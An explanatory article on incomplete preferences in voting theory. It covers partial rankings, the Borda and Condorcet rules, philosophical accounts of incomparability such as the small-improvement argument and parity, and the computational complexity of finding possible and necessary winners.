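# Incomplete Preferences in Voting and Preference Aggregation

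## Rankings, partial rankings and voting rules

Social choice theory is the study of how a group can turn its members' opinions into one decision. Voting theory is the part that deals with ballots and the rules for counting them. The subject took shape in eighteenth-century France, where Nicolas de Condorcet and Jean-Charles de Borda proposed rival ways of counting votes. In the twentieth century, the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining rankings can satisfy five plausible-looking conditions at once, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*.

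Voting theorists usually assume that every voter ranks all the options from best to worst, but real voters often don't. Ranking many candidates is difficult, and sometimes there are too many options for anyone to rank. *Determining Possible and Necessary Winners under Common Voting Rules Given Partial Orders* (Xia and Conitzer, 2011) gives the example of a group choosing among joint plans or ways of dividing up resources. It adds that a person cannot always compare two options. A voter who leaves some options uncompared has incomplete preferences, at least as far as the ballot shows.

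### Preference relations

A preference is a person's comparison of two options. The usual starting point is the relation "at least as good as", written ≽. For any two options x and y, a voter's preference is determined by whether x ≽ y and whether y ≽ x.

| Does the voter hold x ≽ y? | Does the voter hold y ≽ x? | Position on the pair |
|---|---|---|
| yes | no | prefers x to y |
| no | yes | prefers y to x |
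| yes | yes | indifferent: x and y are equally good |
| no | no | x and y are unranked |

A person's preference relation is complete if, for every pair of options, she considers at least one to be at least as good as the other. Economists commonly assume completeness, but people can make choices without it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of someone choosing among five objects who knows that she likes the first one best, so she doesn't need to compare the other four.

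The second property is transitivity: if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z. The best-known argument for it concerns a stamp collector who prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and who will pay 10 cents for any swap she regards as an improvement. If she starts with A, a dealer can swap her C for A, then B for C, then A for B, leaving her with the same stamp and 30 cents less. The argument works only if she keeps paying for each swap whatever trades she has already made, which critics have doubted. For the purposes of voting, transitivity is still a much less demanding assumption than completeness, because a voter who ranks x above y and y above z has in effect ranked x above z as well.

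### Partial rankings and their completions

A voter's ordering is a complete ranking if it is transitive and compares every pair of options. Voting theorists generally also rule out indifference on the ballot, so a complete ranking of three options is one of six possible lists, such as a, b, c.

A partial ranking is transitive but need not be complete. Mathematically, it is a partial order, meaning a relation that is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself), transitive, and antisymmetric (two different options are never each at least as good as the other). Antisymmetry excludes the third row of the table above, so when a partial order leaves two options uncompared, that means the comparison is missing, not that the options are equal.

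A ranking can be drawn with a dot for each option and lines running down from better options to worse ones. A complete ranking of a, b and c is then a vertical chain of three dots. If a voter states only that b is above c, the drawing of this partial ranking has a line from b down to c, and a is a separate dot joined to neither.

To complete the ranking, slide a into the chain. It can go above b, between b and c, or below c, and this gives three lists:

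- a, b, c
- b, a, c
- b, c, a

A completion of a partial ranking is a complete ranking that keeps every comparison the voter made and fills in the others. Xia and Conitzer define it the same way, as a linear order that "extends" a partial one. *Manipulation is Harder with Incomplete Votes* (Dey, Misra and Narahari, 2015) gives a small example, in which a partial ranking with one comparison among three candidates has exactly three completions.

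A voter who ranks b above c but compares a with neither can complete the ranking in three ways. The two open pairs have four combinations, but putting a above b and c above a would form a cycle with b above c, which transitivity forbids. Filling one gap in a partial ranking can therefore settle another. If this voter decides that a is above b, then a must be above c too.

A blank ballot over ten options has 3,628,800 completions. Each voter's ballot can be completed independently, so the counts multiply across voters. If ten voters each make a single comparison among three options, there are 3^10, or 59,049, ways to complete their ballots. Checking every case is therefore usually an impractical way to find out what partial ballots imply, though it is feasible with four voters and three options.

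### Plurality, Borda and pairwise majority

A voting rule takes everyone's ballots and returns a winner, or several if there is a tie. Three rules are enough for most of what follows.

Under plurality, each voter's top option gets one point and the option with the most points wins. The rest of the ranking does not affect the result.

The Borda count gives each option points based on its position in each voter's ranking. With three options, a voter's first choice gets 2 points, the second 1 and the last 0. Equivalently, an option earns one point from a voter for each rival the voter places below it. This second description will be useful when some comparisons are missing.

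Pairwise majority compares options two at a time. In each pair, the option that more voters rank above the other wins. An option that beats every other option is the Condorcet winner.

These rules can disagree even when every ballot is complete. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives an example with 21 voters and four candidates in which each rule elects a different candidate.

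| Number of voters | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 3 | A, B, C, D |
| 5 | A, C, B, D |
| 7 | B, D, C, A |
| 6 | C, B, D, A |

Plurality elects A, with 8 first places against 7 for B and 6 for C, even though 13 of the 21 voters put A last. C is the Condorcet winner, beating A by 13 to 8, B by 11 to 10 and D by 14 to 7. The Borda count elects B, with 44 points to C's 38, A's 24 and D's 20. B's total comes from 13 points against A, 10 against C and 21 against D, since all 21 voters prefer B to D. The choice between C and B is the old dispute between Condorcet and Borda. Condorcet's criterion considers only which pairwise contests a candidate wins, while the Borda count also considers the margins, and scholars still defend both. So even when ballots are complete, there is no agreed correct winner that a missing comparison could hide, and anyone who calls an election result wrong needs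 to explain which standard it fails.

Pairwise majority has a trouble of its own, which Condorcet discovered. Suppose there are three voters:

- the first ranks x, y, z
- the second ranks y, z, x
- the third ranks z, x, y

Suppose three voters submit the rankings x > y > z, y > z > x and z > x > y. Two of the three prefer x to y, two prefer y to z, and two prefer z to x. The group's preferences therefore form a majority cycle, even though each ballot is complete and transitive. There is no Condorcet winner, because every option loses a pairwise contest.

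Plurality and the Borda count do return a result for these three ballots, a three-way tie. Each option has one first place, one second place and one third place, so each gets one plurality point and 3 Borda points. This tie is a definite outcome, because the rule has all the information it needs to place x, y and z level. *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (Grossi, 2021) allows for ties by defining a voting rule's output as a non-empty set of options, which may have more than one member. If the group needs a single winner, it can toss a coin or let the chair decide.

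Duels can also tie when the number of voters is even. Grossi therefore distinguishes a Condorcet winner, which beats every other option, from a weak Condorcet winner, which beats or ties with every other option. An election can have two weak Condorcet winners but at most one Condorcet winner, since two would each have to beat the other.

### Four voters and three options

Now put the pieces together. Four voters have to choose one of three options, a, b and c. These are their ballots:

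| Voter | Ballot |
|---|---|
| 1 | a, b, c |
| 2 | a, b, c |
| 3 | b, c, a |
| 4 | b above c, and nothing else |

Voter 4 is the voter from the drawing, with b joined to c and a off to the side. Set that ballot aside for a moment and count the first three. Option a has two first places and b has one, so a leads on plurality. In the duels a beats b by 2 to 1 and c by 2 to 1, which makes it the Condorcet winner among these three voters. The Borda totals are closer:

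| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Voter 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 4 | 4 | 1 |

Options a and b are exactly level. If there were no fourth voter, the Borda result would be a tie between them, and a coin toss would finish the matter. But there is a fourth voter, and under the Borda count everything turns on that ballot. Here are the points it would add under each of its completions:

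| Completion of voter 4's ballot | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| b, a, c | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| b, c, a | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Option c cannot win, because it can reach at most 2 points. The winner is whichever of a and b voter 4 would rank higher, but voter 4 has not reported that comparison. A complete ballot over three options settles three pairs and gives one point for each. Voter 4 has settled only one pair, giving b a point for beating c. Of the two remaining points, one goes to either a or b, and the other to either a or c.

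Under the Borda count, the result of these four ballots is undetermined, meaning that the ballots and the rule together do not single out one outcome. This is not a tie, because one option finishes strictly ahead in every completion of the ballots. Nor is it a wrong result, because the count has not yet produced an outcome to judge.

The difficulty with voter 4's ballot could have several sources, and the ballot would look the same in each case. Voter 4 may have a full ranking in mind but have run out of time or wanted to keep the rest private. Then there is a fact about who would win with complete ballots, but the people counting don't know it. Or voter 4 may have thought about a and b for a week and still have no ranking of them, in which case the preferences themselves are incomplete and more questioning wouldn't help. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on preferences allows for both, and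 for an intermediate case in which a person could settle the matter in more than one way. One could also blame the Borda count, on the ground that a good rule should be able to work with only "b above c".

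## What it means to leave two options unranked

Voter 4's ballot ranks b above c and leaves a unranked. At least seven states of mind could explain it. Suppose the options are three sites for a town library.

| Why voter 4 has not compared a with b | A test |
|---|---|
| Indifference: a and b are equally good | Improve site a slightly. The voter now ranks it above b. |
| Competing criteria: a is better in some ways, b in others | Ask for a ranking on each criterion. The rankings disagree, and a slight improvement to a does not settle the matter. |
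| Parity: the two are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equal | A slight improvement to a changes nothing, yet the voter easily ranks b above a much worse version of a. |
| Vagueness: "better" has no sharp boundary, and this pair lies on it | Fix exact weights for cost, access and so on. The gap closes. |
| Never having considered a | Describe site a and allow some time. The gap may close. |
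| A ranking that the voter has not reported | Ask again in private. The answer comes at once and stays the same next week. |
| Deference to better-informed voters | Say that nobody else knows more. The voter now wants to compare the two. |

The tests are rough, and some of them overlap. A voter may defer to experts because her own criteria conflict, and exact weights would let her rank the options whether she had left them unranked because of conflicting criteria or because of vagueness. Philosophers still disagree about which description fits the hard cases.

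### The small-improvement argument

A voter who prefers neither of two options is not necessarily indifferent between them. The standard case for this is the small-improvement argument. *Aggregating partially ordered preferences*, by Pini, Rossi and colleagues, describes someone who wants an apartment that is cheap but large, and who therefore cannot compare 80 square metres for 100,000 euros with 50 square metres for 60,000. Suppose the seller of the large apartment takes 500 euros off the price. If the buyer had been indifferent, she would now prefer the large apartment, so if she still cannot rank the two, she was not indifferent before.

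1. At 100,000 euros, the buyer does not prefer the large apartment to the small one, or the small one to the large.
2. She prefers the large apartment at 99,500 euros to the same apartment at 100,000.
3. She still does not prefer the large apartment at 99,500 euros to the small one.
4. Suppose that she was indifferent in step 1. Whatever beats one of two equally good options also beats the other, so after the discount she would prefer the large apartment to the small one.
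5. That contradicts step 3, so she was not indifferent.

None of the three usual relations (better, worse, equal) then holds between the two apartments. Many philosophers call such options incommensurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* traces the argument to the 1950s, when Leonard Savage hinted at it and Duncan Luce published a version that he credited to Howard Raiffa. Joseph Raz later turned the pattern into a test, under which two options count as incommensurable if neither is better than the other and some third option is, or could be, better than one of them but not better than the other. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, treat this test as the start of the modern debate.

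Step 4 uses transitivity, so the buyer's answers show only that her preferences are incomplete or intransitive. Someone more confident in completeness could keep it and give up transitivity instead. Real people's preferences may violate both. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), an experimental study of choice under uncertainty, found the two violations together in its data. A partial ranking is transitive by definition, so the argument does establish incompleteness for voters whose ballots are partial rankings.

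Johan Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza also objected to the small-improvement argument, claiming that its two main premises conflict, so that nobody should accept both. Carlson (2011), in *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued*, replied that changing one premise removes the conflict. van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025), in *Small amendment arguments*, worked out which rationality conditions the argument needs to reveal incompleteness. They also concluded that incompleteness need not make rational choice impossible.

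### The voter may simply be unsure

The main reply is that the buyer may not know which apartment is better for her. Someone looking at two large jars of coins may be unable to tell which holds more. If she adds a coin to the left jar, she knows it holds more than before, but she still can't tell whether it holds more than the right one. Her reports follow the same pattern as the apartment buyer's, yet the jars are comparable. Being unable to tell whether one option is better doesn't show that it isn't better, which is what steps 1 and 3 require.

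*Identifying Behavioral Types* (2026) models agents who have a complete underlying ranking but can tell two options apart only if they are far enough apart in it. Suppose an agent's underlying ranking is x, y, z, and she can tell options apart only when they are at least two places apart. She ranks x above z but cannot separate x from y, or y from z. If x is the large apartment with the discount, y the small apartment and z the large apartment without the discount, she gives every answer that the small-improvement argument requires, even though her underlying ranking is complete.

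Defenders of the argument answer that more information does not help in the hard cases. Andersson and Herlitz give the example of whether Mozart or Michelangelo was the better artist, and doubt that further study or expert advice would settle it. How well this answers the reply depends on what voters are asked. If they are judging a matter of fact, such as which site would draw more visitors, ignorance is the natural explanation for a gap, and evidence could remove it. If they are reporting what they want, there may be no hidden fact for them to be ignorant of. A voter who knows both sites well and still prefers neither after a month is about as clear a case of a real gap as there could be. But an observer who sees only the ballot cannot distinguish her from a voter who would have decided given another month.

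### Parity and vagueness

If a gap survives all this reflection, the philosopher Ruth Chang argues, the two options may still be comparable through a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal, which she calls being "on a par". Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem equal either. Imagine a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone plainly bad. Mozart is comparable with the bad sculptor because he is more creative. Chang holds that a small difference in one respect cannot make two comparable things incomparable, so Mozart must also be comparable with each sculptor back up the series, including Michelangelo.

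Luke Elson objects that an argument by many tiny steps looks like the paradox of the heap, in which one grain never makes the difference between a heap and no heap, so a single grain counts as a heap. Anyone who shares his doubt has no reason to distinguish parity from incomparability.

John Broome thinks that gaps in a ranking are cases of vagueness. In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's volume, he compares a reddish orange with a range of colours that runs from pure red to bluish purple. The reds are definitely redder than the orange and the purples definitely aren't, but for some colours in between, there is no definite answer. On the account of vagueness Broome uses, a vague word has a set of exact meanings, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true if it is true on all of them. Broome calls a gap soft if it is due to vagueness. In a hard gap, it would be definite that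 neither option is better and that the two are not equal. He believes that betterness has only soft gaps.

Broome's original argument relied on his collapsing principle. Roughly, if X is definitely not better than Y, but it is not definite that Y isn't better than X, then Y is definitely better. Elson gave a counterexample. He prefers to holiday in a large country, and beyond that he does not care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland definitely isn't, and France is a borderline case. Applied to France and Ireland, the principle implies that France is definitely better, and so definitely large. Applied to France and China, it implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts the counterexample and relies more on gradation. If we improve one option bit by bit, the case for choosing it should get steadily stronger, and vagueness explains why. Inside a zone of hard gaps,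 nothing seems to change until the option reaches the far edge.

Chang replies that people can settle vagueness by stipulation but cannot settle hard choices that way. Whether to call a balding man bald is a question about words, so people can settle it by deciding how to use "bald." Deciding how to use "better career" would not tell someone whether to become a banker or an interior designer.

If voter 4 leaves a and b unranked because "better" is vague, each way of making it precise gives one completion of her ballot (ties aside), and no completion represents her view better than the others. If a and b are on a par for her, every completion misreports her view, because it ranks a pair she definitely does not rank.

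### Several criteria at once

A voter may leave two options unranked because her criteria conflict, and explaining this takes no special theory of value. In *Social Choice Under Incomplete, Cyclic Preferences*, Heitzig imagines asking each voter, for every x and y, whether x is at least as desirable to her as y. If she has several criteria, she may reasonably answer yes only when x is at least as good as y on all of them. Heitzig sees no reason to forbid this or to limit how many criteria she uses.

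The result can be any partial order, even if each criterion gives a complete ranking, because every partial order on m options is the intersection of at most m complete rankings. The intersection keeps exactly the comparisons on which all the rankings agree. Voter 4's ballot needs two rankings. If the sites rank a, b, c on cost and b, c, a on access, the two rankings agree only that b is above c.

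Even yes-or-no criteria can leave two options unranked. Suppose that only site a is in the town centre, only b and c have parking, and only b has room for a garden. Site b ranks above c because it does at least as well on every criterion and better on one. Site a is better than both on location but worse on parking, so the voter cannot rank it above or below either.

Heitzig concludes that a satisfactory voting rule must accept every quasi-order as a ballot, meaning any reflexive and transitive ordering, with or without gaps and ties. The mathematics is not in dispute, but the conclusion also needs the premise that voters may decline to weigh their criteria against each other. Someone could reply that voting requires them to do so. Requiring an option to be at least as good on every criterion before ranking it above another is also very strict. A voter who prefers b on every important ground,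 but likes the view from a slightly better, would have to leave the pair unranked, and a voter with many criteria would be able to compare almost nothing. This is a reason to let voters weigh their criteria, but it does not show that they always can.

The same two lists, a, b, c and b, c, a, could also be two ways of making a vague "better" precise, or two rankings, either of which a voter might hold without revealing it. All three interpretations give the same partial order.

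### Why a gap is not a tie

Heitzig also argues that the word "indifference" has covered two different attitudes, which he calls equivalence and undecidedness. A voter expresses equivalence by answering yes to both "Is x at least as desirable as y?" and "Is y at least as desirable as x?", and undecidedness by answering no to both.

A voter who considers x and y equivalent may be voting to treat them alike, so that both or neither count as acceptable choices. An undecided voter may instead prefer to leave the choice between them to people who know or care more about it. Heitzig thinks this kind of delegation is common and often sensible, especially if there are many options, or if two options differ only in how they affect a few people.

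Indifference and incomparability also differ formally. Pini and colleagues define indifference between two options to mean that each is at least as good as the other, and incomparability to mean that neither is. Suppose a voter is indifferent between a and b, and between b and c. Then a ≽ b and b ≽ c, so transitivity gives a ≽ c. The same steps in the other direction give c ≽ a, so she is indifferent between a and c.

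Incomparability is not transitive. Voter 4 has not ranked b against a, or a against c, but has ranked b above c. Similarly, the small apartment at 60,000 euros and an identical one at 70,000 are both incomparable with the large one, but the first is obviously better than the second.

If the people counting record each of voter 4's gaps as a tie, then a ties with both b and c, so b ties with c, which contradicts the only preference voter 4 stated. Ties sort options into tiers that can be ranked, but gaps do not. *Arrovian Juntas* (Eisermann 2018) describes indifference as a conviction that two options are equally preferable, and incomparability as a comparison that remains undecided on the available information.

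### No preference, or no information about one

Terzopoulou (2021) begins *Collective Decisions with Incomplete Individual Opinions* with the choice of a date for her thesis defence. The committee members submitted their preferences among several dates in June. Terzopoulou liked early June because it promised a long summer break and late June because it left her more time to write, so she could not rank June 5 against June 25. Asking her again would not have revealed a ranking of the two dates, because she had not made one.

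Terzopoulou distinguishes her approach from that of most computer scientists, who have treated a gap in a ballot as missing information and studied ways of completing it, as Xia and Conitzer do. She assumes instead that people who report no comparison have no preference, so their opinions are intrinsically incomplete. Her assumption covers gaps that could close in principle, such as one between two board games she has never played, as well as gaps that never will.

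Under the missing-information view, the count can't be finished until someone learns voter 4's full ranking. Terzopoulou's view is that the voter has contributed one comparison, which the rule must work with. Neither view is right for all voters. People who recognize only some of the names on a long online list might well form opinions if they had time, while Terzopoulou, with her two dates, would not.

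One of her examples also violates transitivity. A traveller prefers a seaside hotel to a city hotel in summer, and the city hotel to a mountain hotel in winter. She would never visit the seaside in winter or the mountains in summer, so comparing the seaside hotel with the mountain one makes no sense to her. Inferring that comparison by transitivity would give her a preference she does not have. Terzopoulou therefore studies some ballots that are not transitive and so are not partial rankings.

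### Ballots that let voters report more

Voters cannot express most of these distinctions on an ordinary ranked ballot. According to *Axiomatizations of a simple Condorcet voting method* (2025), political elections in the United States typically allow voters to leave candidates off but not to tie the ones they rank. Theorists can then model the unranked candidates as tied for last place. If voter 4 ranks only b first and c second, the ballot becomes b, c, a, the same as voter 3's. The Borda totals are then 4 for a, 6 for b and 2 for c, so b wins because of how the blank was read. Voter 4 had no way to report "b above c, and nothing about a".

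Allowing equal ranks is the easiest improvement. It lets voters express indifference, but undecided voters still have no way to say so, and some will rank the options equally instead.

Pairwise comparisons give voters more freedom, because they can answer some pairs and skip others, but they take much more work. Ten options make 45 pairs, and Heitzig's method asks about each pair in both directions, which takes 90 questions. A ranked ballot needs only one list of ten names. Voters who answer pair by pair can also contradict themselves, for example by preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A.

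In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) simulated how much "undecided" answers help a program learn how one person weighs five considerations. At moderate levels of indecision, a program that could use these answers had an error of 0.014 after 100 questions, on a scale where the largest possible error is 2. The error was 0.16 when the person was forced to choose and resolved every doubt in an ideally well-behaved way, and 0.34 when the program threw away the undecided cases. An undecided answer is informative because it means that the considerations on each side are nearly balanced or hardly matter. Also asking whether the person was torn or indifferent made almost no further difference. That finding concerns learning one person's priorities, though, whereas Heitzig separated the two attitudes because they require different responses from a group.

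The simulated people reported their indecision accurately, apart from some random noise. Flanigan and Si warn that real people might overuse the "undecided" button to save effort.

Freer ballots also create new ways to vote insincerely. Terzopoulou points out that voters can withhold opinions they have or declare opinions they lack. Their incentives to do so depend on the scoring. *Strategic Voting Axioms for Multiwinner Elections* (2026) examines a version of the Borda count that scores every unranked candidate as if it held the highest empty place. With four candidates, a voter who lists only her favourite gives each of the other three 2 points. If she instead ranks them in an order she doesn't believe in, they get 2, 1 and 0, so she lowers the scores of two of her favourite's rivals.

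### The case for requiring completeness

The simplest argument for complete ballots is that they work with every voting rule and nobody has to decide what a blank means. They also give each voter equal influence, whereas voter 4 has settled only one of the three Borda points that a complete ballot awards.

A second argument, about preferences themselves, is that gaps can lead a person through reasonable-looking choices to a bad result. Broome adapts the case of a student of Jean-Paul Sartre's in occupied France, who is torn between staying with his mother and escaping to join the Free French. On Monday the student has a fairly safe route to Britain and decides to stay. On Tuesday only a more dangerous route is open, and he decides to go. He never chose an option worse than the one he turned down, yet he ends up on the dangerous route when he could have had the safe one. This could not happen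 to a person who had a complete and transitive ranking and always chose the higher option.

The student's gap allows the bad sequence but doesn't force it, and he could avoid it by sticking to Monday's decision. Broome holds that on every sharpening of "better", at least one of the two choices was wrong. The argument applies to people who make a series of choices, whereas a voter in a single election marks only one ballot.

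In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson discuss a problem that gaps in preferences also cause when there is risk. Suppose our apartment buyer can choose one of two envelopes, each holding the key to one of her two incomparable apartments. A coin toss decides which key goes in which envelope, and 500 euros is then added to the left one. Both envelopes give her the same chances of each apartment, and the left one has extra money in it, so it seems that she must prefer the left. But however the coin landed, she does not think the apartment in the right envelope is worse than the other one plus 500 euros, so it also seems permissible not to prefer the left. Each line of reasoning rests on an attractive principle, and someone with gaps in her preferences has to give one up. Francis and Gustafsson would keep the principle that favours the left envelope.

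Some philosophers hold that gaps are impossible. They think the logic of comparative words requires that either x is at least as good as y or y is at least as good as x, so every apparent gap must come from ignorance or vagueness.

Even if they are right, it does not follow that ballots should force an answer. Someone who does not know her own ranking may answer at random or with a bias. Flanigan and Si also simulated people who had to choose when undecided. Some tossed a coin, some went by their single most important consideration, and some favoured the candidate most like themselves. The program's estimates of what these people cared about were off by 14 to 24 percent of the largest possible error. On average, its decisions for them were nearly as good as before, but in the worst cases they lost between 17 and 39 percent of what was at stake. The largest loss came from the people who favoured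 candidates like themselves.

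## Possible and necessary winners

Even if voter 4 leaves the ballot incomplete, the people counting can consider every way of completing the ballots that respects the voters' comparisons, and apply the voting rule to each. Konczak and Lang (2005), in *Voting procedures with incomplete preferences*, named the two kinds of option this procedure finds. A possible winner wins under at least one way of completing all the ballots, and a necessary winner wins under every way.

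Only voter 4's ballot is incomplete in the four-voter example, so there are three cases to check. The Borda totals are:

| Completion of voter 4's ballot | a | b | c | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c | 6 | 5 | 1 | a |
| b, a, c | 5 | 6 | 1 | b |
| b, c, a | 4 | 6 | 2 | b |

Options a and b are possible winners, and there is no necessary winner. Option c loses in all three cases. *Characterizing Necessary Losers to Explain Tournaments Solutions* (2026) calls such an option a "necessary loser".

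Every necessary winner is also a possible winner. There is always at least one possible winner, because a voting rule returns a winner for any set of complete ballots, but there may be no necessary winner. As voters add comparisons, the set of possible winners can only shrink and the set of necessary winners can only grow. The two sets coincide once every ballot is complete, and sometimes earlier. For example, if voter 4 adds that b is above a, only the last two rows of the table remain, and b wins in both, so the result is settled even though voter 4 still hasn't compared a with c.

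### Sole winners and joint winners

Konczak and Lang count an option as winning even if it ties for first place. Xia and Conitzer distinguish a co-winner, which is one of the winners and possibly the only one, from a unique winner, which wins alone. This gives four notions: possible and necessary co-winners, and possible and necessary unique winners.

The distinction matters if the four voters use plurality. Option a already has two first places and b has one. If voter 4 puts a first, a wins 3 to 1, and if voter 4 puts b first, they tie at 2. So a is a necessary co-winner but not a necessary unique winner, and b is a possible co-winner that can never win alone. A group that accepts ties can already count a among the winners, but a group that needs a single winner can't yet choose a unless its tie-breaking rule favours a.

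*Collective Decision Making under Incomplete Knowledge* (Lang, 2020) gives an example in which the tie-break matters. Voter 1 says only that a is her favourite, voter 2 says only that b is above a, and voter 3 ranks c, a, b. These ballots can be completed in six ways. Under plurality, c wins or ties for first in all six, so it is a necessary co-winner. If ties go to b first, then a, then c, the winner is b in four cases and c in two, so there is no necessary winner. If voter 2 adds that a is above c, b is certain to win under plurality with this tie-break, while a is certain to be the Condorcet winner because it beats both rivals by two votes to one.

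Konczak and Lang found a simple test for Condorcet winners that checks one pair of options at a time. Option x is a necessary Condorcet winner exactly when it beats each rival even if every voter who has not compared the two is counted as siding with the rival. It is a possible Condorcet winner exactly when it beats each rival if those voters are counted as siding with x. In the four-voter example, a ties with b and with c by 2 to 2 in the first count and beats both by 3 to 1 in the second, so it is a possible Condorcet winner but not a necessary one. Option b can at best tie with a, so it is not a possible Condorcet winner.

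### Testing for a necessary winner

A positional scoring rule, such as plurality or the Borda count, gives a fixed number of points for each place in a voter's ranking. Xia and Conitzer showed how to find the necessary winners under any such rule without listing the completions. Their test can check each rival of a candidate x separately, because x is not a necessary winner if any one rival can overtake it in some completion.

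1. Pick a rival y.
2. Complete each ballot in the way that most favours y over x.
3. Add up the points. If y has more than x, then x is not a necessary winner.
4. Repeat for every other rival. If none of them can overtake x, it is a necessary winner.

This procedure finds the necessary co-winners. To be a necessary unique winner, x must stay ahead of every rival, so a tie in step 3 rules x out. Step 2 can complete each ballot separately because y's lead over x is the sum of its leads on the individual ballots.

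The first three ballots are complete and give a and b 4 points each. The completion of voter 4's ballot that most favours b over a is b, c, a, which adds 2 points for b and none for a. Option b then wins by 6 to 4, so a is not a necessary winner. Voter 4 ranks b above c, so b cannot fall below second place on that ballot. The completion that most favours a over b is therefore a, b, c. Option a then wins by 6 to 5, so b is not a necessary winner either.

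Adding voters who rank a, b, c could change that, since each gives a 2 points and b 1. With two such voters, a ties b at 8 points in its worst case, which makes it a necessary co-winner. With three, a leads b 10 to 9 in its worst case, so it wins alone however voter 4 ranks the candidates.

In step 2, if a ballot doesn't rank x above y, the counter puts y as high and x as low as the ballot allows, and can always do both at once. If the ballot does rank x above y, the counter keeps another option between them only if the ballot requires it to be there. This leaves a block with x at the top and y at the bottom, which can move up or down the ranking.

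The best position for the block containing x and y depends on the voting rule. Suppose a voter with four options says only that x is above y, and the rule gives one point to each of the top two places. If x and y are in places 1 and 2, both score. If they are in places 2 and 3, only x scores, and if they are in places 3 and 4, neither does. The rival y therefore does best against x when the block is at the top or the bottom. Under the Borda count, the block's position makes no difference, because neighbouring places always differ by one point.

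### The mistake in the 2005 paper

Konczak and Lang originally used a simpler test. They calculated the lowest total x could get and the highest each rival could get, and declared x a necessary winner if its lowest total was at least as high as every rival's highest. This test can miss necessary winners because x's lowest total and a rival's highest may not be possible together.

Here is an example with four options, where the Borda count gives 3, 2, 1 and 0 points:

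| Ballot | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| b, c, a, d | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| c, b, a, d | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| b above c, and nothing else | 0 to 3 | 1 to 3 | 0 to 2 | 0 to 3 |

Option b is a necessary winner, although it fails the 2005 test because its lowest total is 6 and the highest for c is 7. The first two ballots give b and c equal scores, and the third ranks b above c in every completion. Option c gets 7 only if the third voter ranks b first and c second, and then b has 8. Options a and d can reach at most 5 and 3.

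The 2005 paper concluded that a computer can quickly find both necessary and possible winners under every positional scoring rule. Xia and Conitzer found the mistake and proved that the conclusion about necessary winners was still correct. The conclusion about possible winners turned out to be false for most of these rules.

### Why possible winners are harder

A candidate x is not a necessary winner if some rival beats it in at least one completion of the ballots. It is a possible winner if there is a single completion in which no rival beats it.

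An example of Lang's shows the difference. Twelve voters have ranked a, b and c, and under plurality a has 5 first places, b has 4 and c has 3. A new candidate y then joins, whose place in the voters' rankings is unknown. Ties go to a, then b, then c, then y. Candidate c can beat any one rival. If three of a's supporters rank y first, a drops to 2 votes, and if two of b's supporters do, b drops to 2. But c needs both to happen, and then y wins with 5 votes. So c is not a possible winner, though it passes the 2005 test because its best total of 3 is at least as high as each rival's worst. Two new candidates could split the five votes 3 to 2, and c would then win if the tie-break put it ahead of the newcomer with 3.

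Plurality is simple enough that a computer can still solve this problem quickly. It first gives x every first place the ballots allow, which fixes x's total. It then tries to assign each remaining ballot to an option that the voter could have ranked first, without giving any rival more ballots than x. This is a matching problem, like assigning workers to jobs with a limit on each job, and fast methods for it are well known.

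The possible winner problem gets harder when a ballot gives points to several options, because one change to the ballot can then change several totals. Xia and Conitzer proved that the problem is NP-hard under the Borda rule by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, which asks whether some of the triples in a given list together contain every item of a set exactly once.

Each item becomes an option in the election, and each triple becomes a ballot. The election also has a strong rival w, a weak option d, and x, the option we are testing. On a triple's ballot, the voter ranks the triple's three items above d but hasn't compared w with any of these four. The other ballots are complete, and they set the scores so that x can win only if w is below d on enough of the triples' ballots. Putting w below d also puts it below the three items, which then each move up one place and gain a point. An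 item that gains a point this way on two ballots catches up with x. So x can win only if the ballots with w below d have triples that don't overlap, and there must be enough of these ballots for their triples to cover every item. A fast way of recognising possible winners would therefore solve every exact cover puzzle.

Each ballot in this construction is almost complete, with at most four unranked pairs and only five places where w can go. But 20 such ballots have 5^20 joint completions, or about 95 trillion. Xia and Conitzer proved that the problem also stays hard with at most four unranked pairs per ballot under k-approval, for any fixed k of 2 or more. This rule gives one point to each of a voter's top k options. Palash Dey and Neeldhara Misra later looked for the smallest number of unranked pairs that keeps the problem hard under various rules.

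### Which rules are hard

Computer scientists usually call a problem easy if it can be solved in polynomial time, meaning that the time needed grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size, such as its square or cube. A problem is in the class NP if a yes answer can be checked quickly given the right evidence, even if nobody knows a fast way to find the answer. Deciding whether x is a possible winner is in NP under the rules below, because a completion in which x wins is such evidence. The hardest problems in NP are called NP-complete. A fast method for one of them would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and computer scientists generally believe that no such method exists.

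For necessary winners, a no answer is quick to check, because a single completion in which x loses proves it. Problems whose no answers can be checked quickly form the class coNP, and the hardest of them are coNP-complete. The coNP-complete problems have a fast method only if the NP-complete problems do. The labels NP-complete and coNP-complete describe how solving time grows in the worst case, so many individual elections may still be easy to work out.

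Xia and Conitzer classified the common rules for elections where each vote counts equally and the number of options can grow without limit:

| Rule | How it picks a winner | Is x a possible winner? | Is x a necessary winner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | most first places | easy | easy |
| Veto | fewest last places | easy | easy |
| Borda | most Borda points | NP-complete | easy |
| k-approval (k of 2 or more) | most places among voters' top k | NP-complete | easy |
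| Maximin | each option's score is its support against its toughest rival; highest score wins | NP-complete | easy |
| Bucklin | the option that needs the fewest top places to appear on more than half the ballots | NP-complete | easy |
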